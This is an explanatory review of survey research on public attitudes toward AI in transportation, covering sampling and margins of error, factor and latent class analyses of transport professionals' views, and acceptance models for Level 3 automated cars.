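# Public attitudes toward AI in transportation: perceived efficiency, equity benefits and ethical concern

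## What people are asked to judge, and how attitudes are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) in transportation is software that drives vehicles, manages roads and railways, or works out routes and prices for travellers. Public attitudes toward it are the beliefs and feelings of the people who ride in those vehicles and share those roads. Governments, companies and universities study these attitudes mainly with questionnaires. The resulting percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which use of AI respondents had in mind, what they were asked to judge, and how researchers recruited them.

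### Uses of AI in transport

Most survey questions are about vehicles. The most familiar use of AI in vehicles is driver assistance, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. An automated vehicle (AV) is any vehicle in which a computer system does some or all of the driving. A driverless vehicle is an AV that needs no human driver on a given trip, and a robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Pollsters also ask about driverless buses, trains and lorries. The consumer research firm JD Power (2026) measures comfort with self-driving vehicles in seven settings, including public transit, commercial vehicles and rides for people who cannot drive because of age or injury.

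Other uses are harder for a traveller to notice. Traffic engineers use AI to time signals and control the rate at which cars join a motorway. Transit agencies use it to plan timetables and look for fare evaders. Police forces and road authorities use it to read number plates from camera images, and navigation and ride-hailing companies use it to choose routes and set fares. Qian, Polimetla and colleagues (2024), in *How do transportation professionals perceive the impacts of AI applications in transportation?*, cite a 2020 US government count of 60 applications in 11 categories. The UK Department for Transport states in its *Transport Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) that some of the most impactful uses, including smart traffic management, go far beyond vehicle automation.

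Engineers grade driving automation on a six-level scale defined in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the human does all the sustained driving, though the car may brake in an emergency. A Level 1 feature helps with either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature with both, while the human supervises constantly. A Level 3 system drives in limited conditions, such as a traffic jam, and a human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over but works only in certain places or conditions; SAE International (2022) gives a local driverless taxi as an example. A Level 5 system can drive everywhere in all conditions. The level describes the feature in use, so one car can operate at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in town. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*,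 found a gap between the scale and how its users understand it, but doubt that a clearly better one would be easy to propose.

### Three judgements

Respondents make three main kinds of judgement about these uses. Qian and colleagues wrote 14 statements covering all three. They put them to transport professionals rather than the public, but the wording is plain enough to serve as an example.

| Judgement | Meaning | Sample statement |
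|---|---|---|
| Perceived efficiency | The belief that AI will save time, money, labour or congestion in transport | "AI can lead to more efficient transportation services and cost-savings" |
| Perceived equity benefit | The belief that AI will make access to transport, or its costs and gains, fairer between groups | "AI can facilitate the discovery of solutions to improve transport equity" |
| Ethical concern | Worry that AI in transport will treat people wrongly, for example through bias, surveillance, secrecy, unclear blame or unjust harm | "Biased datasets used for developing AI systems will lead to social inequalities" |

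Questions for the general public tend to be more concrete. Highways News' *One in three Britons see no benefit to autonomous cars* reports a poll of 2,050 UK adults in which 20% chose better access to transport for disabled people from the benefits offered. This question is about equity, although it doesn't use the word.

One person can hold all three views. A commuter may expect a robotaxi to shorten the trip to work, believe that a blind neighbour will gain even more from it, and still object to its cameras filming the street. Some question formats make such mixed views hard to detect. In *How do people feel about AI?*, Modhvadia describes earlier surveys that placed AI on a single scale from helpful to harmful. Someone who sees large benefits and large harms may pick the midpoint of such a scale, and so may someone who sees neither. Modhvadia's organisation, the Ada Lovelace Institute,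 asks separately about the level of benefit and the level of concern for each specific use.

### Attitudes, intentions and acts

An attitude is an evaluation, such as "I would feel comfortable in a driverless car." A stated intention is what respondents say they would do, such as taking a robotaxi to work if it cost no more than the bus. An observed act is a trip that an operator or researcher recorded. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. They describe a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI, the vast majority of which measure what people think.

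People can fear a technology and still intend to use it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) summarises an Irish study in which people were largely afraid of AI-driven cars yet willing to adopt them as soon as possible. Attitudes and behaviour can also differ because the technology isn't widely available. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports a US survey from February and March 2026 in which 25% of adults said they would feel comfortable riding alone in an autonomous vehicle (AV), while 7% said they had ridden in one. Robotaxis ran in only a handful of cities at the time, so most of those who felt comfortable had little chance to ride in one. The 7% figure also depends on respondents' memory and on what they count as an AV. A driver who has used an advanced assistance system might say yes.

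### Who answers

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, builds its samples. Pew writes to randomly chosen addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and invites the adult in each household who has the next birthday to join a standing panel. For a survey in February 2026, it drew 5,854 panel members, and 5,119 responded. The response rate was 87%, but the cumulative rate was only 3% because it also counts people who turned down the original invitation or later left the panel. Pew knows each person's chance of selection but has to estimate their chance of responding.

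Results from probability samples can't always be compared over time. For the UK government's *Technology Tracker*, Copp, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) invited up to two adults from each of 17,000 random households and surveyed 4,976 people. They advise against comparing their results on electric vehicles, e-scooters and e-cycles with those from before autumn 2024. The make-up of the sample and the way people answered both changed then, so an apparent shift in opinion could have come from the new method.

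Most academic surveys cost less and use an opt-in panel, a pool of volunteers from whom researchers draw respondents, usually to match population quotas. In *Transportation Heartbeat of America Survey Wave 1*, Robbennolt, Beliveau and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,212 people this way, with quotas for race, age, gender, education, income and region. To screen out inattentive respondents, they included two questions that told people which answer to pick, and they excluded anyone who finished in under ten minutes. The sample closely resembles the census on the quota traits, but this cannot show whether people who volunteer for online surveys are more comfortable with new technology than others of the same age and education.

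Online samples are less representative where fewer people are online. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) used online panels in eight countries, and 70% of their Indian respondents were men. They caution that their findings do not represent the general population, particularly in Brazil, India and Nigeria.

A convenience sample consists of whoever the researchers can reach. Qian and colleagues used one because nobody keeps a list of all transport professionals from which to draw at random. They emailed transport agencies, asked recipients to forward the survey link and advertised through professional bodies. A sample like theirs can show which opinions tend to occur together, but it is weak evidence of how common an opinion is.

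The choice of population matters as much as the sampling method. JD Power surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners and balanced the sample to census figures. This excluded people without a car, some of whom might gain the most from a cheap robotaxi or a better bus.

### Weights and margins of error

Weighting corrects a sample that differs from the population on a known trait. In Robbennolt and colleagues' sample, 33.0% of respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 36.5% in the census estimates. To correct this difference, each of those respondents would get a weight of 36.5 ÷ 33.0, or about 1.1. Researchers can only do this for traits on which they have population figures, and censuses don't measure distrust of computers.

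The margin of error measures how far a result might stray by the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √( *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n* ).

Suppose 250 of 1,000 respondents say they would be comfortable in a driverless car. Then *p* is 0.25 and *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.1875. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0137, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 22.3% to 27.7%. If researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true population figure, provided every sample was random and everyone in it answered. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many respondents.

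Published margins of error usually refer to an answer near 50%, where the formula gives its largest value. Neiss reports a margin of 3.8 points for a poll of 666 US adults on driverless cars, which matches the formula. For Pew's 5,119 respondents, the formula gives 1.4 points, but Pew publishes 1.6 because its calculation accounts for the precision lost through weighting. Margins are much wider for subgroups. If 5% of Pew's respondents, or roughly 250 people, have ridden in a driverless car, the margin for that group is about 6 points.

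These calculations don't account for bias in who answered. If 25% of the population is comfortable with driverless cars, and comfortable people are one and a half times as likely as others to complete the survey, the expected result is 33%. Raising the number of respondents from 1,000 to 100,000 shrinks the margin of error from 2.9 points to 0.3, but the expected result is still 8 points too high.

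Two surveys from early 2026 suggest how such differences arise. Pew found that 5% of Americans said they had ridden in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026), while Batur and Pendyala reported 7% in the second wave of the survey that began with an opt-in panel. Each had more than 5,000 respondents, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. It may be due to the make-up of the samples or to the wording, since Pew asked about a "driverless car" and the other survey about an "autonomous vehicle."

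### Agreement items and the middle answer

Many questionnaires ask respondents to rate statements on a scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Researchers commonly add "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" and publish the total, which counts mild and firm agreement equally. Comfort scales raise the same problem. Among Pew's respondents, 7% would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car and another 16% somewhat comfortable, so the comfortable share could accurately be reported as 7% or 23%. Because some people also tend to agree with any statement they are shown, careful researchers include both statements that favour the technology and statements that criticise it.

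Some people choose the middle category, "neither agree nor disagree," because they have weighed the matter and come out even, and others because they do not care or do not know. Qian and colleagues asked whether the data behind AI applications are often unrepresentative of the population, and 45% agreed, 11% disagreed and 44% chose the middle. Excluding the middle group would raise the reported agreement to 80%. A separate "don't know" option helps, but researchers still could not tell people who do not care from those who are evenly divided.

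### The tilt toward driverless cars

Biały and colleagues sorted 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, published between 2011 and 2025, by topic. They classed 29 under security, 26 under healthcare and 10 under autonomous vehicles. Their list of topics does not include traffic management, signals or fares. Nearly 60% of the studies relied on surveys, and 28% covered the United States, far more than any other country.

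The count of ten understates the research on driverless vehicles. The reviewers searched for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" alongside terms such as "public perception," so they could easily have missed a paper on "autonomous vehicles" that never mentions AI. They are less likely to have missed studies of traffic management, since a paper on AI-controlled signals would probably use the term. Qian and colleagues found the same imbalance when they looked for earlier work on how people in the transport sector regard AI. The closest body of research they found was about the general public and autonomous vehicles.

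Some relevant evidence is in other fields. For example, Biały and colleagues classify a US study of number-plate readers under security because its questions concern policing. The lack of evidence on signals and cameras still matters, because answers about cars do not carry over to them. Someone who distrusts robotaxis can refuse to ride in one, but a driver cannot opt out of the signals at a junction.

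## Questionnaires that score efficiency, equity and ethical concern separately

A questionnaire can give each respondent separate scores for expected efficiency, expected equity benefit and ethical concern. Qian and colleagues built one based on 14 statements. They recruited a convenience sample of US transport professionals between January and May 2023, so the results don't show what the public thinks, but the study does show how to measure the three judgements separately and where such a measure can go wrong.

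### Who answered

Sanchez, Qian and Yan (2024) describe the respondents in *AI Applications in Transportation and Equity*, a companion paper on the same survey. About two-thirds were men, 59% were White, 73% had a postgraduate degree and nearly half worked for government. The most common household income was $150,000 or more, probably because the researchers wrote to people in leadership positions.

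Qian and colleagues report 354 respondents in their abstract and 359 in their description of the survey, and do not explain the difference. Of the 359, 270 answered all 14 statements and 253 finished the whole questionnaire. The percentages for individual statements fit totals of between 273 and 285 people, so for each statement, at least a fifth of the 359 gave no opinion. The statistical grouping described below uses the 270 people who answered all 14 statements.

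### The 14 statements

Respondents rated each statement on a five-point agreement scale. The table combines the two levels of agreement into one category and the two levels of disagreement into another. The division between equity and ethics follows Sanchez and colleagues.

| Judgement | Statement, shortened | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | AI can make services more efficient and save costs | 77% | 13% | 9% |
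| | AI can help agencies make data-driven decisions | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| | AI can automate routine tasks and raise productivity | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| | AI can improve travel with personal recommendations | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| Equity | AI can remove bias from government decisions | 27% | 24% | 49% |
| | AI can help find ways to improve transport equity | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| | Proper use of AI can help reduce social inequality | 48% | 35% | 16% |
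| | AI algorithms will exaggerate transport inequalities | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| | AI in decision-making will reduce transparency | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Ethics | Community engagement is important in developing AI | 82% | 12% | 7% |
| | AI development has not engaged communities enough | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| | The transport community has a limited grasp of AI ethics | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| | The data behind AI are often unrepresentative | 45% | 44% | 11% |
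| | Biased datasets will lead to social inequalities | 74% | 18% | 8% |

These professionals were far more confident about efficiency than about equity, but the wording explains some of the gap. Every efficiency statement describes something useful that AI "can" do, and it is easy to agree that a benefit is possible. The statements about inequality and transparency describe harm that AI "will" do, which is a stronger claim. Comparing statements that both use "can" is fairer, and the gap is still large. About 77% agreed that AI can make transport more efficient, and 45% agreed that it can help find equity solutions.

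More respondents agreed than disagreed that AI can reduce inequality, and the same was true of the statement that AI will exaggerate it. Qian and colleagues infer that most respondents think AI has no inherent effect on equity and that the outcome depends on how people use it. This is plausible, but the statement about reducing inequality already included the condition of "proper use."

### From 14 answers to three scores

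Many of the answers are correlated. For example, someone who expects AI to save money will probably also expect it to raise productivity. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying attitudes, called factors, that could account for these correlations. Qian and colleagues settled on three, which they named efficiency impact, equity impact and ethical concern. Researchers choose the names themselves after looking at which statements belong to each factor.

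A loading measures how strongly a statement is tied to a factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the factor accounts for. The productivity statement has a loading of 0.79 on the efficiency factor, which therefore accounts for 62% of the variation in answers to it. The statement that the transport community has a limited grasp of AI ethics has a loading of only 0.49 on ethical concern, which accounts for about 24%. Since 88% of respondents agreed with this statement, it does little to distinguish respondents who are worried from those who aren't.

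The four efficiency statements form a tidy set, with loadings from 0.69 to 0.79. The other two factors are less clearly separated from their neighbours. The statement that AI can help find equity solutions loads on equity at 0.63 but also on efficiency at 0.47. Ignoring smaller loadings, which Qian and colleagues leave out, the model for this statement is

answer = 0.47 × efficiency + 0.63 × equity + remainder,

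where everything is measured in standard deviations from the average. A respondent who is one standard deviation above average on both factors should be 1.10 above average on the statement. Some people may therefore have agreed with it because they think AI is good at solving problems, and not because they expect the solutions to reach poorer travellers.

The statement that AI will exaggerate inequalities also loads on two factors, ethical concern (0.54) and equity (−0.41). Sanchez and colleagues class it as a statement about equity, although its loading on concern is stronger. The overlap reflects a difficulty in the subject matter, since a worry that AI will treat groups unfairly is hard to distinguish from a belief that it won't help them. Efficiency is easier to separate from equity and ethical concern.

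### Sorting respondents into groups

Averages can hide camps of people with different combinations of views. Latent class analysis looks for such camps in the data. It assumes that each respondent belongs to one of a few groups that nobody can observe directly, and estimates the groups from the pattern of scores. The version that Qian and colleagues used is

f(*y* | *z*) = Σ P(*k* | *z*) × f(*y* | *k*), summed over the groups *k*.

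Here *y* stands for a respondent's three scores and *z* for their age, education and self-rated knowledge of AI. P(*k* | *z*) is the probability that someone with those traits belongs to group *k*. f(*y* | *k*) is the distribution of scores within that group, modeled as a bell curve around the group's average. The software looks for the group sizes and averages that make the observed scores most likely.

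One can use the published coefficients to calculate how a person's traits affect their chance of being in each group. In the usual form of such a model, one adds up the coefficients that apply to the person for each group, raises *e* to that total and divides by the sum of the results for all groups. For someone under 40 with a postgraduate degree and moderate knowledge of AI (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), this gives a 62% chance of being in the group that Qian and colleagues call neutral, 31% for optimist, 5% for pessimist and less than 2% for skeptic. For someone aged 40 or over who is otherwise the same, the chances are 46% for neutral, 20% for optimist, 20% for pessimist and 14% for skeptic.

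| Group | Share of sample | Efficiency score | Equity score | Ethical concern score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 51.5% | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.10 |
| Optimist | 25.6% | 0.81 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Pessimist | 14.1% | −1.54 | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| Skeptic | 8.9% | −0.44 | −0.55 | −1.15 |

Each group's average score is an intercept shared by all groups plus the group's own coefficient. The intercept for efficiency is −0.27. The optimists' coefficient is 1.08, so their average is −0.27 + 1.08 = 0.81. The neutral group's coefficient of 0.36 gives an average of 0.09, the pessimists' coefficient of −1.27 gives −1.54, and the skeptics' coefficient of −0.17 gives −0.44.

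Factor scores average zero across the sample, so the group averages, weighted by group size, should sum to zero. Multiplying each group's efficiency score by its share of the sample gives 0.05 + 0.21 − 0.22 − 0.04, which is zero to two decimal places.

The optimists have the highest expectations of both efficiency and equity, yet their ethical concern is average for the sample. The skeptics expect less benefit than average but have the lowest ethical concern. Concern is therefore not simply the opposite of expected benefit, and a single scale from good to bad would not show either combination.

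The habit of agreeing with any statement could also explain the optimists' average concern. All the efficiency statements favour AI and nearly all the ethics statements criticise current practice, so people with this habit would score high on both. The questionnaire has no efficiency statement worded against AI that could help identify these people.

### What the group labels hide

A score of zero represents the sample's average view, which was favourable to AI, but Qian and colleagues treat it as neutral. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average answer on efficiency and cost savings was 3.9, close to "somewhat agree." The neutral group's efficiency score is slightly above zero, so its typical member also expects AI to make transport more efficient.

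The same problem affects the skeptics. Qian and colleagues suggest that this group doubts AI will have much effect on transport, good or bad. A rough calculation from the loadings suggests milder doubts. The skeptics' efficiency score of −0.44 lowers their expected answer on efficiency and cost savings by about 0.3 points, from 3.9 to 3.6, which still leans toward agreement. Their expected answer on whether biased datasets will lead to inequality is about 3.2, near the midpoint. Only the pessimists, at about 2.8, lean toward disagreement about efficiency.

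The number of groups was also partly a choice. Researchers usually compare models with the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra groups. Here it supported either three groups or four. Ethical concern did almost nothing to distinguish the groups in the three-group model, and Qian and colleagues chose four because they wanted concern to help distinguish them. This is a reasonable way to get a richer description, but it makes the result weak evidence that ethical concern divides the profession into distinct groups.

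Some of the groups are very small. About 24 of the 270 respondents were skeptics, and roughly two of those were under 40. The skeptics rated their own knowledge of AI at 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.4 for the whole sample. Qian and colleagues suggest that these respondents are skeptical because they have seen many products sold as AI but few results. The survey didn't test this explanation, and 24 people are too few to establish that knowledge makes professionals skeptical.

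Among respondents aged 40 or over, about 20% are optimists and 14% are skeptics, but Qian and colleagues mistakenly write that the share of skeptics in this age range is nearly double the share of optimists. The error may come from their group profiles, which show that 79% of skeptics and 41% of optimists are 40 or over. Because there are almost three times as many optimists as skeptics overall, optimists are still the larger group in this age range.

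### The equity and ethics statements one at a time

In the companion paper, Sanchez and colleagues avoided the difficulties of factors and groups by analyzing each of the ten equity and ethics statements separately. They used ordered logit models, a form of regression for ranked answers, to test which traits predicted agreement with each statement. Each model had 208 to 210 respondents.

Age did not predict the answer to any of the ten statements, but in further analysis older respondents were more doubtful about efficiency. This is good evidence for scoring the three judgements separately, because an overall score would make older professionals look more worried about AI in general when their doubts were mainly about whether it would work.

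People with postgraduate degrees were less confident that AI can remove bias from government decisions, and they agreed more with three of the five ethics statements. Engineers were more confident than others that AI can remove bias. People who rated their knowledge of AI higher were more likely to think that proper use of AI can reduce inequality. No trait predicted whether respondents thought AI would exaggerate inequalities.

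Individual results like these should be read cautiously. Sanchez and colleagues ran about 90 tests (ten models with about nine traits each). About a dozen results passed the usual 5% threshold, but four or five would be expected to pass by chance. Their closing discussion also conflicts with their results in places. It describes women as more skeptical of AI, but the only gender difference they found in confidence was that women were more confident in AI's ability to remove bias.

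### Whether the statements would work with the public

No published survey appears to have put these 14 statements, or a similar set covering all three judgements, to the general public. The transport studies that Biały and colleagues summarise include questions about particular vehicles, such as driverless cars and a planned driverless metro in Sydney. Many respondents in the Sydney study worried about safety and reliability. The Transportation Heartbeat of America survey also asks about riding in a driverless vehicle, and researchers use acceptance models to try to predict who intends to use one.

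The sample gives little reason to expect that the same groups, with the same kinds of people in each, would appear among the public, though Qian and colleagues think they probably would. About 96% of respondents had a bachelor's degree, while more than a third of US adults have no education beyond high school. In the model, group membership depends on age, education and knowledge of AI, and the public differs from transport professionals on at least two of these.

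Several statements would also be hard for most travellers to judge. Few people outside the profession could know how well its members understand AI ethics or whether its datasets represent the population. Even among professionals, 44% chose the middle answer for the statement about datasets. A public version would need a "don't know" option and concrete examples, such as a city that uses AI to time its traffic lights. It would also need to split statements that combine two claims, since a commuter might expect AI to make buses more efficient without expecting the operator to save money.

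Sanchez and colleagues report that respondents' written comments mentioned job losses, surveillance and the need for public oversight, none of which appears among the 14 statements. The closest statement on jobs is that AI can automate routine tasks and raise productivity, and agreement is scored as a favourable view, although a bus driver who expects to be replaced could strongly agree. A low ethical concern score therefore indicates little worry about bias, secrecy and lack of consultation, but does not measure worry about cameras or who is to blame after a crash.

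### Separate scores for each use of AI

The 14 statements refer to "AI" or "AI in transportation" without naming a use, so a respondent who pictures a robotaxi may answer differently from one who pictures software that finds cracks in a road. *Artificial Intelligence in Transportation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey for the Wisconsin Department of Transportation in which transport professionals in 17 states instead rated the potential benefit and potential risk of AI in each of six areas, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

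| Area | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 3.95 | 4.15 |
| Safety | 4.28 | 3.37 |
| Traffic operations, such as signal timing | 3.91 | 3.33 |
| Generative AI | 4.32 | 3.11 |
| Maintenance of roads, bridges and other assets | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| Digital twins (virtual copies of roads or bridges) | 4.03 | 2.76 |

Autonomous vehicles were the only area where the average risk rating was higher than the average benefit rating. Respondents rated the benefit of AI in traffic operations almost the same as that of autonomous vehicles, but rated its risk 0.8 points lower. If this difference is real, people's answers about AI in transportation as a whole depend heavily on which use they have in mind.

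The survey is too small to be conclusive. It drew 155 responses, but only 34 people finished it and another 13 completed more than half. Most respondents worked at universities or research institutions, and nearly half had doctorates. Chen and colleagues describe substantial differences between agencies and other organisations, such as a median benefit score for autonomous vehicles of about 4.5 among academics and 3 in the public sector, but they do not identify any of these differences as statistically significant. Their risk score combines technical failure, legal liability and ethical harm, and they do not score equity separately. They distinguish between uses of AI but combine some of the judgements that Qian and colleagues keep separate.

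### General questions about AI as a substitute

Researchers who lack public data on AI in transport sometimes use questions about AI in general. In *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, Rafe and Das (2026) used an August 2024 Pew survey of 4,538 US adults on whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on the United States over the next 20 years. They divided respondents into 84 groups by age, gender, race and whether they lived in a metropolitan area, and estimated how far each group's answers departed from the average. For the group that differed most, the odds of a more positive or more negative answer differed from the average by a factor of about 2.4.

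They then combined these estimates with two other measures in an index of the risk of using generative AI in transport. The first was how much chatbots' travel advice changed when the user claimed a different age, gender, race or place of residence, and the second was how faithfully artificial crash records reproduced real ones. They calculated the index for advice on four topics: cycling and walking safety, public transport, driving in bad weather, and congestion pricing.

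The attitude figures are the same for all four topics, because Pew's question mentions none of them. If the public accepted AI advice on icy roads but objected to it on road charges, the index could not show the difference. The index also measures how far each group differs from the average but ignores the direction, so an unusually hopeful group adds as much to the risk as an unusually fearful one. Rafe and Das publish estimates for 12 groups, and the two that clearly differ from the average are both more hopeful.

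Rafe and Das acknowledge that the Pew question does not measure acceptance of AI in transport. They treat the answers as background on where public distrust might make AI harder to introduce. Even this use assumes that the same groups are wary of AI in general and of AI on the roads.

A group's view of one use of AI may not predict its view of another. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a National Centre for Social Research report from the British Social Attitudes survey, found that people with right-wing views were more likely to think the benefits outweighed their concerns across a range of uses. The link with politics was stronger for facial recognition in policing and decisions on welfare eligibility than for some other uses. Biały and colleagues cite a 2020 study of self-driving cars in the United States that found the opposite pattern, with liberals more supportive and conservatives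 more concerned. The two countries differ in many ways, so the contrast may not be due to the use alone.

A general question about AI may also measure attitudes to chatbots. Rafe and Das found that people who had used generative AI expected better effects from AI overall, even after accounting for age, education, income and politics. The survey can't show whether using the tools made people hopeful or hopeful people were quicker to try them. Either way, an answer shaped by experience with ChatGPT is a poor guide to how someone would feel about cameras that read number plates.

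## Expected usefulness, time savings and willingness to use

Researchers usually test whether expected efficiency matters to the public by measuring how well it predicts willingness to use an automated car. They ask drivers how useful, easy to use and enjoyable such a car would be and whether they intend to use one, then estimate how strongly each belief is related to that intention. Usefulness is usually among the best predictors, but most survey statements that measure it are about comfort, safety and general usefulness, and few are about time or money. People who find the technology useful are also more likely to expect to travel more, which could slow traffic.

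### Acceptance models

In the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989, people's intention to use a technology depends on how useful and how easy to use they believe it is. In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues merged eight such models into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). They adapted it to consumers in 2012 as UTAUT2, adding enjoyment, value for money and habit.

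Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues (2020), in *Using the UTAUT2 model to explain public acceptance of conditionally automated (L3) cars*, applied five of the UTAUT2 predictors to Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in limited conditions but may prompt the driver to take over. They left out value for money and habit because nobody could yet buy such a car or get used to one.

| UTAUT2 term | Meaning | Sample statement, shortened |
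|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | Usefulness | It would help me reach my destination more comfortably |
| Effort expectancy | Ease of use | Learning how to use it would be easy for me |
| Social influence | Approval from people who matter to the respondent | People important to me think I should use it |
| Facilitating conditions | Having the knowledge and help needed | I could acquire the necessary knowledge |
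| Hedonic motivation | Enjoyment | Using it would be fun |
| Behavioural intention | Stated intention | I plan to buy one once it is available |

Performance expectancy is broader than perceived efficiency. A driver who expects a calmer journey that takes just as long and costs just as much can still score high on performance expectancy.

### How to read a structural equation model

Researchers usually test these theories with a structural equation model. It combines several answers into a score for each belief, much as factor analysis does, and links the scores with regression equations. Researchers draw each link as an arrow with a path coefficient. A coefficient of 0.38 from usefulness to intention means that if two people are equal on the other predictors and one is a standard deviation higher on usefulness, that person's predicted intention is 0.38 standard deviations higher.

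One belief can also affect intention through another. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, assumes that ease of use raises intention directly and also makes a car seem more useful. The estimates are

usefulness = 0.112 × ease + other terms

intention = 0.054 × ease + 0.382 × usefulness + other terms.

If ease of use rises by one standard deviation, intention to use rises directly by 0.054. Usefulness also rises by 0.112, which raises intention by another 0.043 (0.112 × 0.382), for a total effect of 0.097.

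Calling a coefficient an "effect" is justified only if the arrows in the model point the right way. Researchers choose the directions in advance, and the software estimates the coefficients assuming those choices are correct.

### The L3Pilot survey

Saravanos used data from L3Pilot, an EU-funded project that tested Level 3 cars on public roads and surveyed drivers about them. The analysis came out in July 2026, but the survey ran from April to June 2019 in nine countries and in March and April 2020 in the other eight (Nordhoff, Beuster and colleagues, 2021, *L3Pilot Global User Acceptance Survey, First Phase Data*).

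A market research firm recruited most of the respondents from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and income, and paid them about one euro each. It excluded people who almost never drove and those who answered "I don't know" to every question testing their understanding of Level 3 cars. This left 18,631 drivers, at least 1,000 in each country. Saravanos removed another 28 who gave their gender as "other," because the group was too small to analyse separately. The remaining 18,603 all drive, so the sample leaves out people who might want an automated car because they can't drive.

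The table compares Saravanos's results with the earlier analysis by Nordhoff and colleagues, which covered 9,118 drivers in eight European countries. Both models also account for age, gender and experience with driver assistance.

| Predictor of intention | Eight countries, direct effect | 17 countries, direct effect | 17 countries, total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.135 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
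| Social influence | 0.404 | 0.331 | 0.825 |
| Enjoyment | 0.462 | 0.185 | 0.352 |
| Ease of use | 0.051 (not significant) | 0.054 | 0.097 |
| Facilitating conditions | −0.062 (not significant) | 0.028 | 0.277 |

The predictors together account for 88% of the variation in intention in the European model and 83% in the 17-country model. In the larger model, age, gender and experience with driver assistance each have a coefficient of 0.03 or less in absolute value. Drivers' opinions about the car thus predict stated intention far better than these traits do. The model pools all 17 countries, so it can't show whether the same beliefs matter equally in each.

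Social influence has by far the largest total effect, but this result depends on the model's assumptions about which beliefs affect which. Saravanos, following Nordhoff and colleagues, assumes that social influence affects all four of the other beliefs and that none of them affects it. If people who like the idea of a self-driving car also assume that their friends would approve, some of those effects should run in the other direction.

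Usefulness is the strongest direct predictor in the 17-country model and a distant third in the European one. Saravanos suggests that usefulness matters more across the wider range of countries, but other explanations are possible. The eight European countries supplied about half of the larger sample, and the two analyses used different statements to measure the same beliefs.

The effects of these beliefs are also hard to separate. In the European data, usefulness, social influence and enjoyment have nearly identical correlations with intention (0.72, 0.71 and 0.73), yet their path coefficients range from 0.135 to 0.462. Because the three beliefs tend to rise and fall together, a small change in measurement can considerably alter how much of the effect the model attributes to each. The evidence that all three are closely related to intention is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking.

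A later L3Pilot survey also casts doubt on the ranking. In *User Acceptance of AI in Transport*, Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues surveyed 9,339 drivers in nine countries in February 2021 and added trust to the model. Usefulness was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.360, followed by social influence (0.297) and trust (0.245). Enjoyment, the strongest predictor in the European analysis, had a coefficient of only 0.058. The researchers think differences in the samples, survey design and measures may explain the change. For example, in 2021 they measured social influence by whether owning the car would bring pride or prestige.

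### What "useful" means to respondents

The European analysis measured usefulness with two statements, that the car would help the respondent arrive more safely and more comfortably. Saravanos added two general statements, that it would be useful in daily life and in meeting daily mobility needs. Both left out a statement about using the driving time for other activities, because answers to it were too weakly related to answers to the other statements. The 2021 analysis left out a statement about arriving faster for similar statistical reasons. The finding that usefulness predicts intention is therefore weak evidence that expected time savings predict it.

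The answers to the separate statements are more informative. The table shows the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed. The two surveys covered different countries, so the differences between columns don't show a trend.

| Expected benefit of a Level 3 car | Eight countries, 2019–20 | Nine countries, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving more comfortably | 58% | 55% |
| Arriving more safely | 49% | 42% |
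| Using the driving time for other activities | 42% | 38% |
| Arriving faster | – | 34% |

Comfort was the most widely expected benefit, and speed was the least. In the 2021 survey, 30% of drivers disagreed that the car would get them to their destination faster, and 36% were neutral.

A Level 3 car could still free up time during the trip, but few drivers planned to spend it working. The European researchers asked those who wanted to do other things to choose up to three activities. About 45% chose talking to fellow travellers, 44% surfing the internet or watching videos, 42% looking at the landscape and 17% working, which was only about 7% of the whole sample. In the 2021 survey, 71% said they would want to stay engaged in driving, for instance by touching the steering wheel periodically, which would leave them less free to do anything else.

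These models leave out value for money, so they provide little evidence on cost. In 2021, 59% of drivers agreed that cost would be the most important consideration before buying a Level 3 car. This shows concern about the purchase price, but not whether drivers expected to save money on fuel, insurance or parking. The statements used to measure usefulness did not cover whether automated cars would reduce congestion.

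### Private time savings and road traffic

Private efficiency is the time, money or effort a traveller saves. System efficiency is how well the whole network moves people, and it can fall while private efficiency rises. If a driver can watch a film in a traffic jam, the jam becomes easier to bear, and the driver has less reason to travel at a quieter hour or take the train.

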